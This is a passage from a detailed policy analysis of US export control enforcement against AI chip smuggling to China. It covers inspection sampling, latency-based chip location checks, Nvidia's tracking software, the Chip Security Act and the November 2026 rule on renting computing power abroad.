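**China and Russia.** Matt Borman, then a senior BIS official, joked that Russia, China and everything else each took up 100 percent of the staff's time, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Spreadsheets vs Smugglers*. In 2022 Congress provided $22 million because of the war in Ukraine. BIS used some of it to create 57 temporary positions and later made 56 of them permanent, including 26 in enforcement, so people hired because of Russia could later work on China. The 15 criminal cases that BIS and its partners brought through the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in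 2024 concerned China, Russia and Iran, according to WorldECR's *BIS* (2025). The run of AI chip cases that began in August 2025 suggests that investigators had started to shift their attention by early that year.

**Chips and chipmaking equipment.** The largest recent civil penalties, against Applied Materials and Cadence, were over chipmaking machines and chip design software. Smuggled AI servers have led to criminal charges. Equipment cases suit an agency with few people abroad. Few companies make the machines, and Grunewald notes that smugglers rarely move them across borders because they are so large. The main evidence is often in an American manufacturer's files, whereas a server may pass through several resellers in different countries. A diverted machine can also produce chips for years. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* acknowledges that allies' controls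 on this equipment don't fully match American ones, so a Chinese factory may be able to buy from a foreign competitor.

Torres Trade Law's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes settlements with Exyte, Applied Materials and Teledyne FLIR, all established companies. BIS can punish small front companies by putting them on the Entity List, which takes far less work than prosecuting them. Yet according to Warren's letter, BIS had added no one since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 additions in fiscal 2023. Lack of staff is therefore a weak explanation for a complete stop. Warren cites reports that the administration held back more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, which would make the stop a political choice.

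Only 3 percent of end-use checks in fiscal 2025 took place before shipment. An early check can stop a server from leaving but can't confirm where it ends up. Most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia needed no licence until November 2026, so BIS had no application to prompt an earlier check for those sales. The low share therefore doesn't prove that BIS prefers later visits.

### Does enforcement pay for itself?

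Enforcement brought in more than three times its budget in fiscal 2025, and officials cite this as a reason to fund more agents. Without the Cadence case and the Walker forfeiture, the total would have been about $35 million, or 40 percent of the budget. From fiscal 2022 to 2025, enforcement brought in an average of about $160 million a year, nearly twice the 2025 budget. Enforcement at its present size has therefore paid for itself, but only because of a big case every year or two.

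Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that agents bring in between 3 and 10 times their cost each year. Roll Call puts the cost of the 290 new agents and their support staff at nearly $152 million. For Lutnick's estimate to hold, they would have to bring in between $456 million and $1.5 billion a year, which is more than the whole enforcement unit collected in any year from 2022 to 2025. New agents may also bring in less than existing ones if BIS already pursues the most lucrative cases.

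Revenue is a poor basis for choosing cases because it favours targets that can pay. Suppose an agent can spend a year investigating either a manufacturer that misclassified some exports and can pay $5 million, or a shell company that sends 50 servers a month to China and has no assets. The manufacturer's fine would cover the agent's cost nine times over. Stopping the shell company would bring in no money, but it could keep 4,800 chips a year out of China, at least until its customers found another supplier.

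A large fine for careless sales of AI servers could still stop more diversion than an agent pursuing resellers, if it made server makers screen their customers better. A fine over hard drives gives server makers much less reason to improve their screening.

### How many servers to check

Suppose a share *f* of the servers that should be in a data centre is missing, and an inspector picks servers from the list at random. Each check finds a server in place with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* checks all find one in place with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of discovering at least one gap is therefore

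1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share missing | Chance that 20 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 18 percent | 299 |
| 5 percent | 64 percent | 59 |
| 10 percent | 88 percent | 29 |
| 50 percent | Over 99.9 percent | 5 |

An inspector can detect a large diversion with a few checks, even in a very large data centre, but small thefts are much harder to find.

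The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a missing server. If they mistake replicas for real servers half the time, a 10 percent gap is as hard to detect as a 5 percent gap, and inspectors need 59 checks instead of 29. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the machines work and looking for tampered labels. They also suggest verifying a chip's identity with its built-in cryptographic key, a test that a dummy server could not pass.

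The formula also assumes that inspectors sample from all the servers, but in practice they travel to particular sites. If five of 100 sites, each with ten servers, have sold everything, 5 percent of the servers are missing. Checking 20 servers chosen at random from the full list has a 64 percent chance of finding a gap. Checking all 20 servers at two random sites has only a 10 percent chance, because the servers at each site are either all present or all missing. When smugglers empty whole sites, inspectors do better to visit many sites briefly than a few thoroughly.

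The number of inspections needed depends heavily on how many chips each site holds. Grunewald estimates that inspectors would need to make 70 visits a month per million chips to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. If visits are randomly timed, a 95 percent chance of reaching a given site in that period requires an average of three visits. Seventy visits a month is 420 in six months, enough for 140 sites with about 7,000 chips each. If the million chips were instead with resellers who had 40 each, there would be 25,000 sites, and inspectors would need 75,000 visits in six months.

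Grunewald estimates that inspections would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 per visit. That is very little compared with the chips' value of around $50 billion, but small resellers, where investigators and journalists have repeatedly found diversion, would be far more expensive to cover.

### Random, risk-based and concentrated visits

BIS mostly chooses which buyers to visit by looking for red flags. If the red flags are reliable, this finds more violations than visiting at random. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 buyers divert servers, and that BIS can make 100 visits. Random visits would find five of them on average. If 200 buyers show red flags and 30 of those divert servers, 100 random visits within that group would find 15 on average.

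But the other 20 smugglers face no risk of a visit. Once smugglers learn which features attract attention, more will avoid them, for example by buying an older company instead of founding a new one. If BIS reserved 20 of its 100 visits for buyers without red flags, it would find about 12.5 smugglers on average instead of 15. In return, every buyer would face some chance of a visit, and BIS would learn whether its red flags still worked.

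BIS could also concentrate its visits in one country. If five countries have 100 buyers each and BIS can make 50 visits a year, spreading them evenly gives every buyer a 10 percent chance of a visit. Making all 50 visits in Malaysia raises the chance there to 50 percent. In the earlier model, if a server resells for 150 percent of its legal price, a smuggler who has already sold it and risks only a fine equal to the legal price stops when the risk exceeds 40 percent. Concentrating the visits would therefore deter such smugglers in Malaysia, but spreading them evenly would not deter them in any of the five countries.

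This depends on demand. At the prices of late 2026, a smuggler's profit far exceeded such a fine, so even the certainty of a visit would not have deterred a smuggler who risked only the fine. Visits can still be useful in such a market if they lead to prison sentences or persuade suppliers to cut a buyer off.

Smugglers can also move. If Malaysia becomes risky, a broker can set up a company in Thailand, and the total quantity smuggled may hardly change. Moving costs money, because the broker needs new premises, new freight agents and perhaps new officials to bribe. If it raises handling costs from 10 to 20 percent of the legal price, the risk needed to deter the smuggler at a resale price of 150 falls from 40 to 30 percent. Concentrated enforcement is therefore still useful, but less so than if smugglers could not move.

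Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, described a similar problem with the Entity List, calling it a "whack-a-mole game" because listed companies reappear under other names, according to WTTL's *Eztevez Asks Hill for Funds to Meet Workload*. He preferred to ban everything above a technical threshold. The licence requirement of November 2026 similarly covers five countries at once, so smugglers gain less by moving between them. It does not cover India, one of the routes that C4ADS found.

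### Locating chips by network delay

BIS would need fewer inspectors if it could check chips' locations remotely. The method closest to use measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a key that only it holds and sends it back. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light.

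Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time means at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would require a round trip of at least 26 milliseconds.

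A slow reply proves much less. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that congestion and indirect routes can delay internet traffic, so a chip in Johor could take 40 milliseconds to reply. The method is also weak near borders. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from China, so a landmark there could rule China out only if the reply arrived within 1.3 milliseconds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method's precision relatively low, but distinguishing Johor from Shenzhen requires little.

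If the landmark in Singapore accepted any reply within 30 milliseconds to allow for slow networks, smugglers could pass the check with a chip in Shenzhen on a fast private line. They could also take control of a landmark and falsify its measurements, or extract a chip's secret key and let a device in Malaysia answer for it. More landmarks and tighter time limits make a fast line less useful, but they don't protect the keys.

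Smugglers could also disconnect the chip. A missing report would be suspicious, but chips in transit or storage don't report either, and some break. In one group of 1,056 chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, 4,500 out of a million chips would stop reporting for innocent reasons each year, more than twice the number of end-use checks BIS makes. Someone would have to decide which ones to investigate. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that such systems only report a location and leave enforcement to others. It proposes an additional chip that would act against non-compliant devices.

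Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a total below $1 million over several years, although both rely on the same study by Brass and Aarne. Even $12.5 million is about what 24 of BIS's proposed new agents would cost. Estimates of the time needed range from about one to four years.

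Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS could, without needing a network, ask an owner to send a chip with a particular serial number to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 5 percent of chips were missing, 59 random requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, and no inspector would have to travel. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

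### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can locate its chips. Customers install it on their servers, and it sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software could not switch a chip off or change how it worked, a design meant to calm fears of back doors. Jacobs thought it would do little against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

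Nvidia has since reduced that freedom. In November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, three days before its chief executive appeared before the Senate, Nvidia said it would make the software, called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also promised physical inspections after delivery.

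The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia says it has tens of millions of chips in service in approved countries, so the share covered is probably below 1 percent. The new requirement will raise that share, but Nvidia has not announced a timetable or penalties. The requirement applies to neoclouds but not to the small resellers and shell companies that appear in many smuggling cases.

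TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but provides cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for the last two generations. A dishonest operator may therefore find it easier to fake data from H100s and H200s, which are Hopper chips. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it.

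### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of verification. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

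By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately said during technical discussions that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.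 The company now requires foreign customers to run software that locates chips, so it is hard to argue that tracking can't be done. It is more reasonable to doubt whether tracking can resist determined smugglers.

The bill may change less than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Commerce could choose network checks or settle for "periodic" audits at the customer's site. Rehman argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, because owners who know the date can prepare. The replicas in the Supermicro case support this argument. The requirement would apply only when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a server already installed in Malaysia could stay there without any new mechanism.

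### Informants, private auditors and better data

Informants could also help BIS choose whom to visit. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would also protect them from employer retaliation. The House still had to vote on it.

An informant could have received between $25 million and $76 million for the $252 million penalty against Applied Materials. An employee who exposed a shell company with no money would receive nothing, so the rewards would reinforce the bias towards solvent companies. Paying a fixed sum for each recovered server or each conviction would avoid this, though BIS would need a budget for it. The bill would also require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, which would add to the workload of agents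 who already have 26 cases each.

Grunewald proposes that AI chip importers pay BIS-accredited private auditors to carry out the inspections. BIS would need only 6 to 14 people to run the programme, though Grunewald's estimate is uncertain, and the number of auditors could grow with the market. Smugglers might hire the most lenient auditor, but BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself and repeating some of their inspections.

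Better data could help BIS choose its targets. After leaving BIS, Borman said the agency needs more information about controlled goods leaving third countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). American export declarations cover a server's shipment to Malaysia but not its re-export to China. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* describes how software could connect scattered records, for instance by showing that a supposed tractor maker shares a phone number with a supplier to the Russian military. Better analysis would also identify more suspected shell companies, and BIS would need more agents to investigate them.

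## The November 2026 rule on remote access and its reporting duties

A Chinese developer that can't get a smuggled server can rent a server abroad instead. Port seizures and location checks don't prevent this, because the chips stay at their declared location outside China. Until late 2026, most lawyers thought such rentals needed no American permission. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for the larger ones.

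### How much Chinese companies rent

Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes several rentals. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, made a deal for computing power in Malaysia that TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* puts at $2.5 billion. ByteDance is also reportedly the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. One forecast put the largest cluster the two companies share, in Southeast Asia, at about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That is roughly 570,000 H100-equivalents, not far below Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

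Tencent's price works out to $640,000 for every eight chips. A smuggled B300 server cost about $570,000 at the time, so renting cost more, although the rent presumably covered the building, electricity and repairs. By November 2026 sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million or more for the same server, which gave any company that could rent abroad a strong reason to do so.

Rented and smuggled chips are only partial substitutes. China does not let its technology companies send private data out of the country, so a model customised with a Chinese client's data has to be trained in China, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Chinese companies also use Southeast Asian data centres to serve customers outside China, and a smuggled server in Shenzhen is a poor replacement for those.

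ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a simulation that starts with known projects, such as the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, adds ranges for data centres in other regions, and multiplies the result by a guessed factor to allow for undiscovered rentals. The four big American cloud companies all declined to say what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms.

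King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates a range for China's rentals. The low end is the total of reported rentals, about 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the high end, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity set aside for leading American AI laboratories. The remaining 9 million or so includes everything available for anyone to rent, so it is weak evidence of Chinese use. King thinks the true figure is probably near the low end.

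Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress expects remote access to provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk estimates that the share was already more than a third. The sources disagree about the size of the rental market, but by most of these estimates it is at least as large as the stock of smuggled chips.

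Companies in China can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest models. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre, but during training the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the building.

### What now needs a licence

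A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company based elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware:

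| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

INF Tech's rental was about seven times the threshold if its chips were B200s, and Tencent's was 45 times the threshold. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary buyer import each year without a licence. It is also far below the level that matters for the largest models. A customer running 758 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations, where European duties begin, and over ten years to reach 10^26.

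A company could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several providers. Thirteen such rentals could together perform 10^25 operations in about a month, although the customer could not easily use them for a single training run. Splitting the chips among one provider's buildings would not help, because BIS adds up the computing power at *linked data centers*, which are sites connected to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

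Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that BIS has not settled whether an operator must add up the access it gives to separate Chinese companies. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s, the operator needs a licence if BIS counts them together, at 15.8 million TPP, but not if it counts them separately, because each is well below the threshold.

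BIS also looks beyond the direct customer. A data centre can fall under the rule if it rents chips to a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese firm or supplies a model to one, though the operator may never have heard of the Chinese firm.

A server can fall under the rule long after its delivery. If a data centre in Johor replaces a Malaysian bank with a Chinese AI developer as its customer, BIS treats the change as a transfer, even though the server hasn't moved. The operator then needs the licence, whether or not it took part in the original import. Sellers must warn recipients about this, as Jones Day notes, which will make it harder for an operator to claim it didn't know.

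BIS will decide these applications case by case, a less strict standard than the presumption of denial for sending the same chips to China. The agency has not said how many rentals it expects to approve.

### Presumed knowledge

Before November, a server maker had little legal reason to ask who rented the machines it sold to a data centre. It must now obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

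This should make it easier to bring cases based on awareness of a "high probability" of diversion, which BIS had never done by 2024. Officials can now ask for the seller's file on a data centre, and if there is none, they can rely largely on the presumption to make their case. The file still protects an honest seller if the renter supplied false information for it. Tan lists some ways a renter can do this, such as using a shell company to hide its owners or a virtual private network to hide where its users are.

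### The 90-day deadline and the exception for recommendations

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, so an operator that applies after 17 December 2026 will miss the deadline if its case takes the average time. Applications under a new and disputed rule may well take longer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that BIS does not define "significant volume", which leaves some operators unsure whether they need to apply. According to Tan, many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so a refusal could end a contract with most of its term remaining.

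The rule exempts one use by letting data centres provide any amount of computing power for a *commercial recommender system*, a tool that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The supplier must file the customer's name, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. A system that generates text, images or other new content doesn't qualify.

ByteDance is an obvious candidate for the exemption, since TikTok relies on recommendations. But the exemption covers only chips that customers use exclusively for recommendations, and the same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight. An inspector in the machine room could not tell the difference. Katten also found a contradiction between the rule's introduction, which requires operators serving recommender systems to have a licence after 90 days, and the regulation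 itself, which exempts them. It advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### An old rule with a new meaning

BIS also announced a new reading of its October 2023 rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says this phrase always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power. On that reading, some operators in Southeast Asia have been breaking American law for three years, and BIS wants them to report themselves.

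Few people had understood the law this way. According to WilmerHale, BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In May 2026 Tan called the rentals "perfectly legal". An operator accused of a violation in 2024 could quote BIS's advice in its defence.

Operators still have to decide whether to report their own violations. Bosch reported its sales to Huawei and paid a penalty equal to half their value, according to BIS's *News and Updates*, while Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments. The cases differ in other ways, but the difference in penalties is large enough to tempt an operator to come forward if it expects investigators to discover the violation anyway. An operator has more reason to stay silent if it thinks the new interpretation would fail in court.

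WilmerHale also doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The House has passed the bill, but it has not become law.

### Five countries, the Emirates and the monthly reports

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who will use them. This requirement addresses ordinary smuggling. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur that could buy 40 servers without approval in October now has to wait for BIS to consider the sale.

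In July BIS approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence, as part of an agreement that includes Emirati investment in American data centres. Holland & Knight explains that the exemption applies only if all the parties have prior approval, and that other transactions there need a licence. The worldwide limit on renting to Chinese companies also applies to Emirati data centres.

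For American-owned buyers in the five countries, monthly reports from the supplier replace a licence. A separate article in National Law Review (2026) lists what the reports contain. The table shows these contents alongside the other information the rule produces.

| Source | What BIS learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly report on a US-owned recipient | Parties and their parents, destination, further end users, product, TPP, quantity and date | Who rents the chips, and whether they are still there |
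| Licence application for another buyer in the five countries | Who wants the chips and for what, before they ship | Whether the buyer keeps its promises |
| Licence application for a large rental | The Chinese customer and the amount of computing power | Smaller rentals, and what the customer actually runs |
| Filing for a recommender system | The customer, the TPP and the supplier's checks | Whether the chips also do other work |
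| A data centre's customer checks | Nothing, unless BIS asks for them | Customers who lied |

The monthly reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so BIS should learn of a 1 December shipment by 4 January, much sooner than under the Diffusion Rule's twice-yearly reports. The rule does not require the reports to include serial numbers, so an inspector who finds 1,000 H100s can confirm the quantity but not whether these are the chips in the report.

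The suppliers also report on the buyers least likely to be shell companies. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, Tan writes, so the reports could cover a lot of hardware. They would show BIS how much computing power Microsoft or Oracle sent to Malaysia each month, but not how much of it Chinese customers used. This is a gap because the limit on rentals applies to American-owned data centres too. No regular report covers a foreign data centre's full customer list.

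### What Malaysia can and can't see

Malaysia has the legal power inside its borders that BIS lacks. Since July 2025 it has required permits to export AI chips, which gives its officials grounds to stop an undeclared server at the port and punish the sender without applying American law. The rule is less useful for finding the server, because a smuggler who labels chips as something else will not apply for a permit, and a server that passes from one Malaysian company to another within the country does not need one.

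The gap Epoch AI found between Chinese and Malaysian server trade records covers 2024 and 2025. Most of that period came before the permits, so the figures can't show whether the permits worked. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Singapore told reporters in November they were investigating whether companies had sent servers onward through Malaysia, contrary to their declarations.

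The trade minister's plan, which The Vanguard USA reported in November, would make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Electricity use alone can't show how many chips a data centre holds. One drawing 10 megawatts could hold about 6,250 H100s at full power, or 8,300 at three-quarters power. It could also hold fewer chips of a newer model that uses more power, or ordinary servers with no restricted chips. Malaysia first needs a reliable declaration to compare the electricity readings with.

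In December the minister said officials do not know who imports the chips. This is a bigger problem than the imprecise power data. If a trading company brings in the servers and sells them to a data centre, the operator may be able to name only the trading company. If the trading company sends them to Shenzhen instead, no data centre has anything to disclose. Officials would need to require importers to make the declaration too, and to record serial numbers at the border.

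BIS will see licensed sales to Malaysian buyers and shipments to American-owned ones, and Malaysia could see what each building contains and how much power it uses. The two governments would catch more evasion by comparing their records. Washington weighs a country's cooperation when it reviews licences, and it has threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations. The threat may work on a government that wants more data centres, but even willing officials can't name importers they haven't identified.

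### A rule that Commerce did not want to own

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the administration was split over whether to issue this one. Commerce and other agencies had already disagreed over whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

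BIS also released the rule at an awkward time. President Trump left that day for Asia to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce, and Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive over ties to Megaspeed's former head came within days of the release. Press reports about Megaspeed had made further delay hard to defend. Critics inside the government may still influence how the rule works in practice, because the department that did not want to claim authorship of it will decide the licences and choose which operators to investigate.

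For a time, Nvidia went further than the law required. It asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which also stopped sales that the new rule would have allowed with a licence, or without one if the buyer was American-owned. A manufacturer's halt takes effect faster than any licensing system, and smugglers can't appeal against it. But it also cuts off honest customers, it doesn't affect servers that distributors already hold, and Nvidia can end it at any time.

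Huang was back in charge by the Senate hearing of 3 December. The location software that Nvidia now requires foreign AI cloud companies to run does not address rentals, because a rented chip still reports its location from where it is supposed to be.

The political argument often confuses smuggling chips with renting them abroad. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the companies used chips that nobody may sell to them, but the chips weren't necessarily smuggled, because all four companies could have rented them in Malaysia or Japan.

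### The extra work for BIS

The number of rental licences should be manageable. If Chinese companies rent 1.03 million H100-equivalents, at most about 1,350 data centres can each provide them with over 12 million TPP. Even that maximum would add only 4 percent to the 30,500 applications BIS processed in fiscal 2025, and the true number must be much smaller because a few huge clusters make up much of the total. Sales to the five countries could require far more licences, since small buyers need them too.

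Checking the rentals will be harder. An end-use check tests whether chips are where they should be, and in this case they are. To find an undeclared Chinese customer, an export control officer would have to examine contracts, payments and ownership records, often in a country where the officer can't demand any of them. Cloud providers could monitor what customers run, but they generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. BIS will need staff with accounting and computing skills as well as staff who can identify servers.

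The presumption of knowledge moves some of this work to sellers. A server maker can refuse to supply a data centre operator that won't identify its customers, and it can do so without a foreign court's permission. But it has much less influence over an operator that already has all the servers it wants.

### Where the demand may go

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor could in principle rent the same kind in Texas. Tan predicted this before the rule came out and argued for closing both routes together, as the Remote Access Security Act would allow. Chinese companies seem to have preferred Southeast Asia, probably because American agencies can watch them more easily in the United States. The rule may now push some of them to rent there. That would be an advantage if Washington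 values intelligence about Chinese AI developers, though officials have not given it as their aim.

Others may turn to smugglers. If the rule displaces a tenth of the estimated 1.03 million H100-equivalents and those customers buy smuggled chips instead, they would need about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025. The licence requirement for the five countries also makes new servers harder to obtain. Both changes push up the price in China, so rising prices over the winter will not show whether the rule has worked.

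Malaysian operators whose Chinese tenants have to leave could also add to the supply of smuggled chips, because they may be left with idle servers and large debts. A thousand B300s would be worth about $69 million at the American price of $550,000 per server, and more than $375 million at the prices Shenzhen sellers were asking in late November. An operator can't readily sell them to another company in Malaysia, since transfers within the country now need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned. BIS would do well to visit operators soon after it refuses them a licence.

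Some companies will rent less, buy Chinese chips, or split their work across rentals below the threshold. The threshold is low enough that splitting work this way is more practical for a start-up than for ByteDance.

### Objections from operators and host governments

Operators complain mostly about having to know things that their existing contracts don't require customers to disclose, such as who uses a customer's models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to renegotiate contracts with customers, who may then have to change the terms they offer their own customers. Operators also have to track how much TPP each group of customers can use across linked sites, even though cloud systems constantly move work between machines. Katten recommends that lenders investigate customers before financing a data centre and treat a breach of the rule as a possible default. A project in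 Europe with one opaque tenant could therefore find it harder to borrow, even if BIS never examines it.

These costs are real, but they fall most heavily on operators who can't identify their largest customers. A company renting out 758 H100s is supplying hardware worth about $19 million, so it is reasonable to expect it to find out who owns the customer.

Host governments object that Washington is regulating services between foreign companies on foreign soil. They stand to lose revenue if Chinese customers leave, and Tan warns that the burden could push data centres towards Chinese chips, and later towards Chinese technical standards. That danger is limited for now because Chinese manufacturers don't have enough AI chips to export, but it will grow if they produce more.

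China could also retaliate. When BIS extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China responded with broad controls on rare earths, and both sides suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. An administration that wanted to preserve the truce could keep the remote-access rule in force but approve most licence applications.
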